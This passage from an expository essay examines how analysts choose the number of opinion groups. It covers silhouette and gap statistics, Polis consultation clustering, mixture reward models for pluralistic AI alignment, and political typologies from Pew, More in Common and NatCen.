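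When opinions lie on a line, cutting an evenly spread population into k equal parts divides W by k². Two groups therefore leave a quarter of the original spread even when there are no real camps, so a split into two is evidence of camps only if it leaves less than that. If opinions form a single bell curve, cutting it down the middle leaves about 36 per cent of the spread, so the gap is smaller for two groups than for one, and the method chooses one group. For a large population spread equally over the six positions in the earlier example, the gap would be −0.65 for one group, 0.85 for two, 1.98 for three and 1.81 for four. The method would choose three groups and keep the nearby camps separate.

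The answer still depends on the reference. An even spread is a reasonable way to represent data with no groups, but it is not the only one, and it lacks some features of real opinion data, such as statements that nearly everyone supports.

### Do the groups come back?

A different check is to see whether the same groups return when the data change slightly. Tibshirani and Walther's version, called prediction strength, works as follows:

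1. Divide the people at random into two halves and run k-means on each half separately.
2. Assign the people in the second half to the nearest centres from the first half.
3. For each group in the second half, work out what share of its pairs of members the first half's centres also place together.
4. Take the lowest of these shares as the score for k, and choose the largest k that scores above a threshold such as 0.8.

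Using the lowest share keeps large, stable groups from hiding small ones. The check can also return one group, since a single group always scores 1.

Groups can be repeatable without being separate. If people are spread evenly along a line, k-means with two groups will split every large sample close to the middle, and nearly everyone will be grouped with the same people each time. The two groups would easily pass a resampling test, even though no gap divides them. Resampling is better at exposing groups that depend on a few people than at showing that a population has camps.

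Researchers can also check groups by changing how they measure distance. Duchin and Tapp use two measures for ranked ballots. One counts the pairs of candidates that two voters rank in opposite orders, and the other counts how many places each candidate moves. They prove that if two blocs are tight enough and far enough apart, both measures must produce the same two groups. Under one common criterion, this is guaranteed if every ballot lies within some distance r of one of two centres and the centres are more than 10r apart. In 73.5 per cent of 1,070 Scottish council elections, the two measures gave exactly the same pair of central ballots. In the rest, the choice of measure, which few voters would know about, changed the result at least slightly.

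### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Could a better index settle the matter? In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved a limit on what any method can do if it takes only the distances between people and returns a partition. He considered three properties that one might want:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number does not change the partition.
- Richness: every possible partition is the result for some set of distances.
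- Consistency: if members of the same group move closer together and members of different groups move further apart, the partition stays the same.

No method has all three properties, though each sounds reasonable. A case with three very tight camps, two of them near each other, shows why. Richness requires the method to merge the nearby camps at some distances and keep all three separate at others. Consistency then requires it to merge them whenever they are close enough together and the third is far enough away, and to separate all three whenever they are all far enough apart. If we start with distances that require a merger and magnify them all by the same factor until they require separation, the method must change its result, but scale invariance forbids that.

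The silhouette violates consistency in this kind of case. With pairs at 0 and 1, 10 and 11, and 15 and 16, its score was highest for three groups. If the first pair moves ten points further away, to −10 and −9, nobody has moved closer to another group, so the three groups are if anything more distinct. Yet the score is now higher for two groups, at about 0.88, than for three, at about 0.85.

Under the theorem, people can still be grouped, and some partitions may still be better than others. A method can have any two of the properties. A method that joins the closest people until k groups remain lacks only richness, because the analyst has fixed the number of groups. A method that joins everybody within a set distance of each other lacks only scale invariance, because the analyst has decided how large a difference counts. In both cases, the analyst makes a judgment that the distances don't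 determine.

One can also reject consistency. When one of three camps moves very far away, treating the other two as a single group may be a sensible summary of the main division. So the theorem alone is weak evidence that the number of viewpoints is arbitrary, but better evidence that a developer who claims to have read the number straight from the data has overlooked an assumption.

### Groups or a continuum

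Rousseeuw noted that methods such as k-means "always come up with k groups, whatever the data are like". Before asking how many groups there are, a developer needs some reason to think people fall into groups at all. Opinions could instead vary gradually, as they did on Zhang and colleagues' two scales of values.

The best evidence for distinct groups is a sparsely populated region between them. Each person's silhouette value can help find one, because people near a boundary score close to 0. Rousseeuw demonstrated this with Belgian students' ratings of how much twelve countries differed. When the countries were divided into two groups, India was placed with the Communist countries but scored −0.04, so it fit about equally well in either group. One such case is no problem for a partition. But if a large share of participants scored near 0, the boundary would run through a densely populated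 region, and people on either side of it would have more in common with each other than with those at the far ends of their own groups.

Duchin and Tapp point out that real elections have no independent record of whether voters were polarised, so when a method finds no clear blocs, the reason may be either the voters or the method. They therefore also tested their methods on artificial elections. With two blocs, the silhouette score clearly favoured two groups, even when the ballots in each were widely scattered. With three blocs of 200, 200 and 600 voters and scattered ballots, the scores for two and three groups were about equal. A low number of groups is thus weak evidence against an additional camp, especially if its members vary a good deal.

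For most contested questions, it seems safest to assume that opinion varies gradually until someone finds a gap between groups. Dividing a continuum into groups can still be useful, in the constructive sense that Hennig describes, but the number of groups is then a choice about how much detail to show.

### How Polis forms groups

Polis is open-source software for large online consultations. Governments, parties and campaigners have used it, and Anthropic has used it to gather public views on rules for a language model. The organisation that sets up a consultation, the convener, poses a topic and supplies some opening statements, and participants can add their own. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software turns their votes into groups:

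1. Participants agree, disagree or pass on one short statement at a time. The software records these votes as 1, −1 and 0 and fills each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who voted fewer than seven times.
2. Principal component analysis reduces each person's votes to a position on a two-dimensional map. The first axis is the combination of statements along which participants vary most, and the second captures as much as possible of the variation that remains.
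3. To save computing time, k-means first sorts people into 100 small clusters. It then combines these into two, three, four and five larger groups.
4. The software selects the number of groups with the highest silhouette.
5. A new number replaces the one on display only after it has come out best four times in a row, so that the map doesn't keep changing as votes arrive.

In 2015, close to 2,000 people used Polis to discuss how Taiwan should regulate Uber, as part of a public process called vTaiwan. Moderators removed unsuitable or repetitive statements, and the software dropped people who had cast too few votes, which left 1,238 participants and 98 statements. The participants fell into two groups, one for Uber and one against it, but both supported liability insurance for drivers.

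The map kept only part of the variation in these people's votes. Its first axis, which followed the dispute over Uber, accounted for 22 per cent, and its second, which mostly reflected attitudes to regulation, accounted for 6.2 per cent. The other 72 per cent or so had no effect on the grouping. If some participants differ from everyone else on a matter that neither axis reflects, they appear on the map among people they disagree with, and no value of k can separate them.

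Missing votes are another difficulty. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis consultations, each with at least 100 participants. The median consultation had 128 statements and about 32 votes per participant, so a typical participant voted on only a quarter of the statements. Filling in the missing votes with averages pulls people towards the middle of the map. To compensate, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number the person voted on. For a typical participant, this doubles the distance. Small and colleagues call the approach "somewhat ad hoc". It also makes the map poor evidence on whether opinion is continuous, since a crowd or a gap in the middle may partly reflect how many votes people cast.

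Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects that filling in missing votes assigns people attitudes they never expressed. He adds that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and that minimising total squared distance can leave some people in a group whose centre is far from their position. He suggests methods that build a guarantee of fair representation into the calculation. These objections concern the groups themselves, so a better way of choosing k wouldn't answer them.

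The software also affects which statements get votes. It usually chooses statements to show participants at random, but gives better odds to those that are new, that separate people on the map or that have drawn agreement. Under the formula Gelauff reports, a statement whose ten votes are all agreements is 121 times as likely to be shown next as an otherwise identical one whose ten votes are all disagreements. (A bug replaced this weighting with equal odds from March 2025 to July 2026.) A statement of an unpopular minority view may therefore collect few votes, which makes it harder to identify the minority by its support for that statement.

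### What happened in 119 consultations

Gelauff found the reported number of groups for 114 of the 119 consultations, and 74.6 per cent of these had two groups. He then recalculated the number from scratch for 112 consultations, using the final votes and keeping Polis's other settings, including the limit of two to five groups.

| Groups | Reported by Polis | Recomputed from final votes |
|---|---|---|
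| 2 | 74.6% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 10.7% |

The number changed in 42 of the 112 consultations, or three in eight. It rose in 33 and fell in nine.

The two calculations differ because Polis starts each update of the map from the previous axes, group centres and number of groups. Its result can therefore depend on the order in which votes arrived and on when moderators removed statements, as well as on the votes themselves. When Gelauff repeated the calculation with six random starts on 180 consultations, the groups were identical in 97.8 per cent of cases, so chance in the starting point does not explain the difference.

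Most of the changes may have gone upwards because consultations often show two groups early on, when there are few votes, and the inherited starting point and the four-in-a-row rule then make this number hard to replace. Gelauff does not test this explanation. He also cautions that the recomputed numbers are different from the reported ones but not more correct. The exported files don't include the intermediate states, and he could not reproduce the reported groups from those files, so some of the 42 changes may come from differences between his reconstruction and the live software.

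Even with that caution, the finding weakens the case for the common practice of presenting the number of groups as a discovery about the public. Gelauff notes that press coverage, facilitators' reports and research papers all tend to lead with that number. A result of two might mean that the public has two camps, that the software divided a united public because it had to return at least two groups, or that it merged two camps because a third was much further away. Twelve of the recomputed results were five, the highest number the code allows, and some of these might have been higher without the limit.

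The developers can reasonably defend k-means as predictable and easy to interpret. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, from the non-profit behind Polis, accepts that there is "no one 'right way'" to detect groups and that k-means can find only limited kinds of pattern. But participants see the map during the consultation, and a handful of groups helps them understand where they stand, what others think and where agreement might lie. A more accurate method that nobody could follow might help them less. Grossi makes a related point about democratic legitimacy, arguing that people should be able to replicate the calculations behind a public process. Polis currently does not fully meet that standard because its exports leave out the history on which the groups depend.

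Readability justifies the upper limit of five groups better than the lower limit of two. One group is easier to understand than two, but Polis excludes that option because a silhouette score can't be calculated for a single group. This matters most when participants largely agree, because a map with two outlined groups may suggest a division that their votes don't support.

Conveners can deal with much of this without new software. Gelauff recommends that they run their own analysis after voting closes, when they can clean the data and use all the votes. A convener could keep the simple map for participants and then test whether two groups fit better than one, whether similar groups appear when the votes are resampled, and whether another index gives a different number. If the results differ, the convener can publish the range and explain why they chose their number.

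## How many groups preference data can reveal

Latent class analysis and Polis group people by their answers to the same statements, but people who rate chatbot responses seldom judge the same pairs. To group them, a developer has to predict what each person would think of responses they never saw. A mixture of reward models does this by fitting k reward models instead of one, each representing a group, and estimating each group's share of the population.

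### Fitting several reward models at once

Let w be a group's share and r its reward model. The probability of everything one person chose is then

P = Σ w × Π σ(r(y) − r(y′))

The product runs over the person's comparisons, in each of which they chose y over y′, and the sum runs over the k groups.

Fitting this formula involves a circular problem. Nobody can train a group's reward model without knowing who belongs to the group, and nobody can tell who belongs without the reward models. Expectation-maximisation (EM) gets around this by alternating between the two tasks. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use this version:

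1. Start with k copies of the model, equal shares, and a rough division of people from k-means.
2. For each person, multiply each group's share by the probability that its model gives to all of that person's choices. Rescale the results to sum to 1, which gives the person's probability of belonging to each group.
3. Retrain each group's model on everyone's choices, weighting each person by their probability of belonging to that group. Set the group's share to the average of those probabilities.
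4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, or until little changes.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and one person's three choices have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 under the first group's model and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 under the second's. The products are 0.336 and 0.06, so the person has an 85 per cent chance of belonging to the first group. Based on the first choice alone, the chance would be 73 per cent.

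Some methods assign individual judgments, rather than people, to groups. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses EM to assign each ranking separately. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lets the groups' shares vary with the prompt, and trains the reward models and the shares together without EM. In both methods, one person's judgments can count towards several groups.

All three methods need the developer to supply k, the number of groups. Li and colleagues set it to 4 for one dataset and 12 for another because they knew that the first contained rankings by four criteria and the second 12 demographic profiles. Shen and colleagues prove that when groups' choices differ, any single reward model has a minimum error that rises with the size of the difference. This is a reason to use more than one group, but it doesn't help a developer choose between two and twelve. Their training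 penalises uneven shares among the reward models so that none dominates. A developer who asks for ten groups will therefore tend to get ten active ones, whether or not people's preferences fall into ten groups.

Chidambaram and colleagues tried to choose k, the number of groups, from data. They fitted several values and checked how strongly the best of the resulting models favoured the responses each type of user preferred. In both of their test cases, the improvement peaked or levelled off at four groups. Four was correct for the first case, which they had simulated from opinion polls in four countries, but one too many for the second, which they had built from three invented personalities.

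Their check also used validation data from every type of user, which they could generate because they had created the types. For real use, they suggest collecting extensive preferences from "a small set of diverse users". Whoever picks those users would decide in advance which differences between people matter. Model size also affects the choice of how many groups to use. In Li and colleagues' experiments, each group had its own added parameters, which together came to 13.5 per cent of the original model's size for four groups and 40.5 per cent for twelve.

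### Different groups, identical data

A more basic difficulty is that two different sets of groups can produce exactly the same data. Statisticians call such a model unidentifiable, and adding participants cannot show which set is correct.

Li and colleagues give an example with four responses, A, B, C and D. Suppose all four are replies to someone who is grieving. A and B are well written, and C and D are clumsy. A and C are religious, and B and D are secular. In one population, half the people rank the replies A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C, so there is a religious camp and a secular camp. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D. The first half of this population prefers the religious reply when both are well written and the secular reply when both are clumsy, and the second half has the opposite preferences.

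| Replies people rank | Religious and secular camps | Camps that switch |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | half ABC, half BAC | half ABC, half BAC |
| A, B, D | half ABD, half BAD | half ABD, half BAD |
| A, C, D | half ACD, half ADC | half ACD, half ADC |
| B, C, D | half BCD, half BDC | half BCD, half BDC |
| A, B, C, D | half ABCD, half BADC | half ABDC, half BACD |

Rankings of three replies show that people split evenly between A and B, and between C and D. They can't show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, because no ranking of three includes both pairs. BIC can't settle this either, since both possible groupings fit the data equally well. Only rankings of all four replies can distinguish the two groupings.

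The general result concerns the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. A person picks a first choice with probability proportional to e^r, then picks a second from what remains in the same way, and so on. Adapting earlier work on voting, Li and colleagues show that a mixture of k such models is unidentifiable when the number of responses in each ranking, m, satisfies

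m ≤ 2k − 1

Two groups therefore need rankings of at least four responses, three groups need six, and twelve need 24.

The proof considers groups that give one response its own score and rate all the others equally. The probability that such a group produces a given ranking depends only on where that one response is placed, so m numbers describe the group, one for each place the response can take. If m is less than 2k, then for any 2k such groups, some combination with positive and negative weights must equal zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two mixtures of different groups that make identical predictions. The theorem therefore shows that some sets of groups cannot be recovered from short rankings, but it does not rule out recovering others.

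Li and colleagues also studied the problem with artificial data. Each response was a list of k whole numbers, and each group ranked responses by a different position in the list. The researchers trained a small language model on rankings of two to eight responses, then measured how often it put new rankings in the right group. When the rankings had only two responses, the model did little or no better than guessing for three or four groups, even after the researchers increased the number of rankings from 1,000 to 100,000. Longer rankings raised accuracy.

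Some errors were unavoidable, because a single choice often fits more than one group. If the numbers in each list are independent, someone who knew every group's rule could still place only about 58 per cent of pairs correctly with three groups and 47 per cent with four, compared with 33 and 25 per cent by guessing. The model's results were close to guessing, so it had also failed to learn the groups' rules.

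### Longer rankings

The most direct remedy is to ask people to rank more responses, but few would carefully rank 24 replies to one prompt. Li and colleagues instead lengthen the rankings by generating extra responses with a base model, which has had no preference training, and placing them all below the responses already ranked. This assumes the extra responses are worse. When the researchers scored them with models trained on each criterion, over 81 per cent fell below the existing responses and none reached the top two.

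The full method did much better than earlier methods based on pairs. On the dataset with four criteria, it put 71 per cent of rankings in the right group, compared with about 27 per cent for three earlier methods and 25 per cent for guessing. On the dataset with 12 profiles, it reached 57 per cent, compared with 18 to 20 per cent for the earlier methods. The generated responses account for only part of the improvement. Without them, the method's accuracy at predicting which of two responses ranks higher fell from 75.0 to 70.7 per cent on the first dataset.

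Li and colleagues prove that the groups become identifiable once there are at least k extra responses, provided that each group gives those responses distinct scores. However, the proof relies on knowing how often each group would rank a generated response first. The method doesn't measure this. It puts every generated response at the bottom, even a blunt, unpolished reply that one group would have liked best. The gain in accuracy is useful, but it comes without new human judgments, so it doesn't show that people's own choices are enough to identify the groups.

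### Several judgments from one person

Linking judgments to the person who made them adds information. In the example of the grieving user, it would be enough for each person to compare A with B and then C with D to tell the two kinds of camps apart. People who choose A also choose C if the camps are religious and secular, but choose D if the camps switch. A developer who deletes the identifiers that link a person's judgments, perhaps for privacy, loses this evidence.

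Asking a person the same question twice answers a different question. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that an even split on a pair has at least three explanations: everyone wavers, two firm camps oppose each other, or nobody has a preference and the form forces them to choose. They prove that repeated judgments separate lasting disagreement from wavering:

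(disagreement between two people) − (disagreement between one person's two answers) = τ / 2

Here τ measures how much people's settled preferences vary. When choices split 60 to 40, two randomly chosen people disagree 48 per cent of the time, whether the two sides are firm or everyone wavers. If the sides are firm, people asked twice always repeat their answer, so the gap between how often they disagree with each other and how often they disagree with themselves is 48 points. If everyone wavers equally, the two rates are the same and the gap is zero. Letting people express no preference reveals the third explanation, forced choice.

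A developer could collect repeated answers from a small subset of participants. However, the formula assumes that people give their second answer independently of their first. If someone remembers their first answer and repeats it to seem consistent, their view will seem more stable than it is. τ measures how much lasting disagreement a question produces, but not how many groups the disagreement comes from, since two camps and a continuous range of views can have the same τ.

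With enough varied comparisons from each person, a developer could work out individual preferences without assuming any groups. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this takes at least as many different comparisons per person as the reward model has features. Language models represent a response with thousands of features, and few people would make that many comparisons.

### Three candidates instead of two

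Chidambaram and colleagues propose a less demanding change: showing each person three candidate responses and asking for the best. They show that comparing only two responses at a time can hide opposing groups. Suppose half the population scores a religious reply 2, a balanced one 0 and a secular one −2, and the other half gives the opposite scores. Every pair then splits 50–50 because the two groups' preferences cancel out, and the data look the same as data from people with no preferences.

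Asking people to choose among all three replies distinguishes a population split into religious and secular camps from one with no preferences. In the split population, the religious and secular replies each get about 44 per cent of first choices, and the balanced reply gets 12 per cent because each camp has a reply it likes better. People with no preferences would choose each reply a third of the time.

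The researchers draw on a theorem from econometrics, under which the whole distribution of preferences can be recovered if a very large number of people each make one choice among three options. This does not contradict Li and colleagues' condition that two groups need rankings of at least four options, because the two results make different assumptions. Li and colleagues' condition covers one fixed set of responses, each with its own score. The econometric theorem assumes that people score responses by weighing known features, such as relevance and style, so the same few weights show up in choices among many different sets of responses.

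The theorem also requires that the responses vary in every relevant way and that the options each person sees be unrelated to that person's preferences. A developer can meet the second requirement by assigning prompts at random. Logs of ordinary chatbot use are unlikely to meet it, because religious users, for example, may ask more religious questions.

Offering three candidates instead of two made the groups identifiable in principle, but in practice the improvement was modest. In the test with three invented personalities, two were exact opposites and each simulated user made one choice. When users chose between two candidates, the best model for each of the opposed personalities predicted 52 and 55 per cent of choices correctly. With three candidates, both figures rose to 58 per cent, but accuracy for the third personality fell slightly, from 65 to 63 per cent. These results were still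 below the 71 to 77 per cent reached by models trained with the true labels and plentiful data.

### How many groups improve prediction

A developer can also ask how many groups are useful for predicting new judgments, without trying to find the true groups. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested this on several collections of ratings. One language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a short description of the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers measured usable information by how much the second model's error fell when it was given information about the rater. They tested this on people whose ratings were not used in training.

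To form groups, they took 100 of these descriptions at random and searched for the set of two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's ratings when each person was matched to one description. They then matched each new person to a description using some of that person's ratings, and tested the predictions on the rest. Because the models work from the meaning of the text, this method can group people who rated entirely different items.

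In a dataset of ratings of how toxic chatbot conversations are, sorting people into two groups kept 60 per cent of the usable information that a model gets from seeing a person's own ratings. In a dataset of Americans' answers to an opinion survey, two groups kept 51 per cent. In both datasets, eight groups did roughly as well as giving each person their own description. Grouping worked much less well on two other large datasets, about hate speech and moral judgments, though it still kept at least 20 per cent. Sorensen and colleagues say that the method may have missed the best groups there, or that the disagreements may be harder to sort into categories.

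They suggest that most raters in the first two datasets may fall into very few "modes". The results fit that reading, but they would look similar if raters varied along a continuum. Splitting an evenly spread population into two groups removes most of its squared spread, and splitting it into eight removes 98 per cent. The gap statistic takes this effect into account. The comparison is rough because squared spread is a different measure from prediction error. Still, the two modes in the toxicity ratings were described as people with a high tolerance for offensive language and people with a strong reaction to it, which sounds more like two ends of one scale than two separate groups.

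The opinion survey offers better evidence of political groups. One of its groups consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, though the method had no access to those labels. In the toxicity data, the four groups were spread almost evenly across every demographic category, so a developer who had divided raters by age or ethnicity would have missed them.

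Prediction accuracy can indicate the right number of groups when the groups are distinct and the data are good enough. In Li and colleagues' dataset of twelve profiles, accuracy at predicting which response ranks higher rose from 65.2 per cent with four groups to 69.6 with eight and 76.4 with twelve, the correct number, but only to 76.7 with sixteen.

In other cases, the number of groups that predicts best depends mostly on how much data there is. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) used a language model to simulate 200 people, based on long interviews with real people. They drew 4,000 users from these 200, gave each user five comparisons, and fitted mixtures by EM to estimate the population's average preferences. Two groups did better than one, but three and five did worse than two, although the population contained 200 different sets of preferences. They suggest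 that more groups left too little data for each, or that EM settled on a poor solution.

Their own method, the sign estimator, beat all of these mixtures without forming any groups or tracking who made which choice. It trains one reward model to match the majority's choice on as many pairs as possible, regardless of the size of each majority. With ample data, it disagreed with the population's true average preferences on 8 per cent of pairs, compared with about 12 per cent under ordinary training. A developer who needs only the average preferences may therefore not need a mixture.

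The sign estimator's guarantee assumes that people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. Suppose 70 per cent of people slightly prefer one response and 30 per cent strongly dislike it. The average preference can then be against the response, but a slight majority of choices will favour it, and so will the sign estimator. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that without further assumptions, anonymous choices cannot reveal the average. Even a correct average leaves out how people disagree, which is what a pluralistic model has to represent.

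### What a component stands for

A mixture model's accurate predictions don't show that its components are communities. The four "groups" in Li and colleagues' first dataset are helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, and one person could apply all four. In MiCRo, a component might correspond to a type of request, such as coding questions, on which most people want the same thing. Chidambaram and colleagues accept that real preferences probably lie on a continuum, but defend discrete types as a standard approximation that is easier to interpret and needs less data.

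This makes the number of components a poor basis for deciding how many viewpoints an answer should present. To treat a component as a viewpoint that some people hold, a developer needs evidence from outside the fitted model. One check is whether the same people are still grouped together when they judge new topics. Another is to show people the description of their group and ask whether it is right. Sorensen and colleagues leave asking people how well represented they feel to future work, but their method makes this feasible because it describes each group in plain language that its supposed members can read and reject.

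## How political researchers settle on a number of types

Political researchers have long described opinion groups in terms that their members can recognise. In 1987 the Times Mirror newspaper company sponsored a survey that sorted Americans into ten political groups, and its newspapers printed a quiz that readers could mail in to learn which group they were in. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, continues the project and published its ninth edition in June 2026. Such typologies use larger and more representative samples than most preference data, and every participant answers the same questions, but researchers still have to choose how many groups to report.

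### Pew's nine groups

In *Beyond Red vs. Blue*, Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues (2026) sorted 10,357 American adults into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions about government, the economy, immigration and other subjects. They used k-medoids, which works like k-means except that the centre of each group is an actual respondent rather than an average. The groups range from the No Apologies Right to the Leftward Progressives, and the largest, the Order and Opportunity Left, makes up 18 per cent of the public.

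Pew's researchers chose the number of types by comparing several possible groupings. They wanted the members of each group to have similar views, the groups to differ clearly from one another, and each group to be large enough to analyse and to be meaningful. A silhouette score can help with the first two requirements. The third depends on how many people Pew can afford to interview and what its readers will find informative.

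Pew also reported nine groups in 2021, and Bradley Jones described that choice more fully (Pew Research Center, 2021). He considered at least ten clustering methods, about 50 candidate questions and between six and eleven groups, which together allowed trillions of combinations. He first tried an automated search that kept the best groupings, altered them slightly and tested them again. It scored each grouping by how well it explained opinions not used to form the groups, such as views on abortion and President Biden. After tens of thousands of rounds, the search had found no workable solution, though it showed which questions contributed little. The team then reviewed hundreds of groupings and settled on one after many video calls.

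Jones considered only groupings with six or more groups, so the team could not have reported two or three. That limit suited the team's aim of finding divisions within the two main parties. Jones found it reassuring that nearly all the groupings resembled one another. The resemblance is good evidence for the broad patterns but weaker evidence for the number of groups, because a nine-group solution can look much like an eight-group one with a single group split.

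Two decisions in the 2026 edition also made the groups look more distinct. Kiley and colleagues formed the groups using only registered voters and people who follow government at least some of the time, which left out less engaged people, whose combinations of views are less common. The researchers then assigned everyone else to the nearest group. A viewpoint held mainly by disengaged people therefore could not form its own group.

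The researchers' other decision was to widen the distance between the middle answer and the answers on either side for 12 questions with five-point scales. Changing the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, for instance, would put mild agreement and mild disagreement four points apart instead of two, while mild and strong agreement would stay one point apart. This is sensible if the side a person takes matters more than how strongly they take it. But a gap between groups on the recoded scale is partly a result of the recoding, so it is weaker evidence of a gap in opinion.

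The number of groups has changed over the years:

| Edition | Groups | Including Bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 10 | 11 |
| 1994 | 9 | 10 |
| 1999 | 9 | 10 |
| 2005 | 8 | 9 |
| 2011 | 8 | 9 |
| 2014 | 7 | 8 |
| 2017 | 8 | 9 |
| 2021 | 9 | none |
| 2026 | 9 | none |

Bystanders were people who had not registered to vote and took little interest in politics. Through 2017, researchers set them aside before forming the other groups, but since 2021 Pew has sorted such people into the same groups as everyone else. Counting the Bystanders as a group removes the apparent increase from eight groups to nine in 2021.

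Pew also moved from telephone interviews to an online panel in 2021, and from k-means to k-medoids. According to Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2021), it also used people's warmth towards each party to form the groups. The 2005 inputs had included party identification itself, according to Mystery Pollster (2005), whereas Kiley and colleagues formed the 2026 groups without using party affiliation. Because the methods changed so much, the series can't show whether American opinion has become more or less fragmented. The groups can also change while their number stays the same. The 2021 edition had a Populist Right and an Ambivalent Right, and the 2026 edition has an Unconventional Right and a Pragmatic and Polite Right.

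### Seven segments, or six

More in Common, an organisation that works to reduce political division, published a rival American typology, *Hidden Tribes*, in 2018. It based the groups on what it calls core beliefs, such as moral values, ideas about parenting and how dangerous people think the world is. *Britain's Choice* (Juan-Torres, Dixon and Kimaram, 2020) then described seven segments of the British public, which *Shattered Britain* (More in Common, 2025) replaced with seven new ones. *Dividing Lines Voter Classification* (Moller Vallgarda, Fisher and Khriakova, 2024) explains a separate classification of voters by the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), a British research institute.

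| Typology | Sample | Basis for the groups | Method | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More in Common, US, 2018 | 8,000 | Core beliefs and political activity | Hierarchical clustering | 7 |
| Juan-Torres and colleagues, Britain, 2020 | 10,385 | Core beliefs | k-means | 7 |
| More in Common, Britain, 2025 | 13,464 | Core beliefs, plus conspiracy thinking, populism and other new measures | Principal components, then k-means | 7 |
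| Moller Vallgarda and colleagues, Britain, 2024 | 5,578 | 12 questions on politics and values | k-medoids | 6 |

Hierarchical clustering, the method behind *Hidden Tribes*, starts with every person in a separate group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. It produces every possible number of groups along the way, and the analyst decides where to stop. More in Common decided in advance that each tribe had to contain between about 500 and 2,000 of the 8,000 respondents, which limited the number of tribes to between four and sixteen.

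The lower limit of 500 people came from the survey's design. Some questions went to only a quarter of the respondents, so a tribe of 500 would give 125 answers, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and a smaller tribe's figures would be too imprecise to compare. The smallest published tribe has 6 per cent of the population and the largest 26 per cent, or about 480 and 2,080 people in a sample of 8,000. The tribes therefore span the whole permitted range, and the limits may well have affected the result. With a sample ten times as large, the same minimum would have allowed tribes of well under 1 per cent of the population.

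More in Common says that there is no definitive correct number of tribes, but that with more than seven, some would have been hard to tell apart, and with fewer, some would have contained people too different to share a label. This is a reasonable defence of seven as a description. More in Common also reports that a person's tribe often predicts their political views better than their party does, which suggests the description is useful. However, the comparison somewhat favours the tribes, because seven categories can carry more information than two or three parties, and the inputs used to define the tribes included ideology and political activism.

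In Britain, the number of segments stayed at seven, but the segments themselves changed. More in Common expected the groups in *Britain's Choice* (2020) to remain relevant for several years because it had focused on underlying values, not current issues. Five years later, it divided most of the old Loyal Nationals between two new segments, the Rooted Patriots, who want to preserve institutions, and the Dissenting Disruptors, who want radical change and distrust the whole system. Another old segment, the Disengaged Traditionalists, has no direct successor.

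More in Common attributes the revision partly to events such as the pandemic and the rise in the cost of living. But it also says the desire for disruptive change and the anti-system beliefs that define the Dissenting Disruptors were new inputs to the model. Many people may already have held those views in 2020, when the model could not group them together. Running the 2020 questions and method on the 2025 sample would help show how much opinion had changed.

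NatCen's researchers searched more widely, trying over 7,000 combinations of questions and more than 30,000 groupings, and recorded a silhouette score for each. NatCen says it wanted groups that were distinct and "large enough to be politically important and analysable", so the team did not simply take the highest score. They also checked whether the groups in strong candidates differed on issues outside the 12 questions. That check matters because the best score among 30,000 groupings will be high partly by luck. A stronger test would be whether the same six types fit a new sample equally well.

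Britain can be divided into six types or seven without either count being a mistake. None of NatCen's 12 questions asks about conspiracy theories or tearing up institutions, so its method could not have used those views to separate the Dissenting Disruptors from other types. Two of the questions ask whether people support a party and how interested they are in politics, so NatCen's types differ partly in political engagement, and two people with the same opinions could belong to different types.

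### Fixing the number at two

Some researchers choose the number of types based on what they want to measure. In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) divided Americans into two groups in each of ten surveys from 1988 to 2024, because they define polarisation as division into two sharply distinct opposites. Always using two groups also lets them compare different years, and countries with different numbers of parties.

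The surveys included the same 14 questions about social issues, economic policy and racial inequality. For each year, the researchers reduced the answers to three dimensions with principal component analysis and split the respondents into two groups with k-means. They then used the original answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, to calculate the average distance between the two groups' mean positions, the spread of opinion inside each group, and how equal the groups were in size.

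The distance between the groups rose from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024, an increase of 64 per cent. Nearly all the increase came between 2008 and 2020, and the figure fell slightly by 2024. The other two measures hardly changed. The left-leaning group moved further left, while the right-leaning group's average position stayed almost the same. In 1988 the two groups had about the same average view on abortion, but by 2024 they disagreed substantially.

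The distance between self-described Democrats and Republicans also grew. That distance can grow because people move to the party that already matches their views, even if nobody's views change. Young and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping people by their answers alone.

Their results are good evidence that the main division in American opinion has widened, but they can't show that Americans form two camps. Suppose that answers to all 14 questions follow bell curves, with no gap anywhere, and that the correlation between any two questions rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The distance between the two k-means groups would then grow by about 64 per cent, just as in the real data, only because people's views on different issues had become more consistent. (The spread inside each group would shrink by about a tenth in this example. In the surveys it stayed roughly constant, so opinions must also have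 spread out somewhat.)

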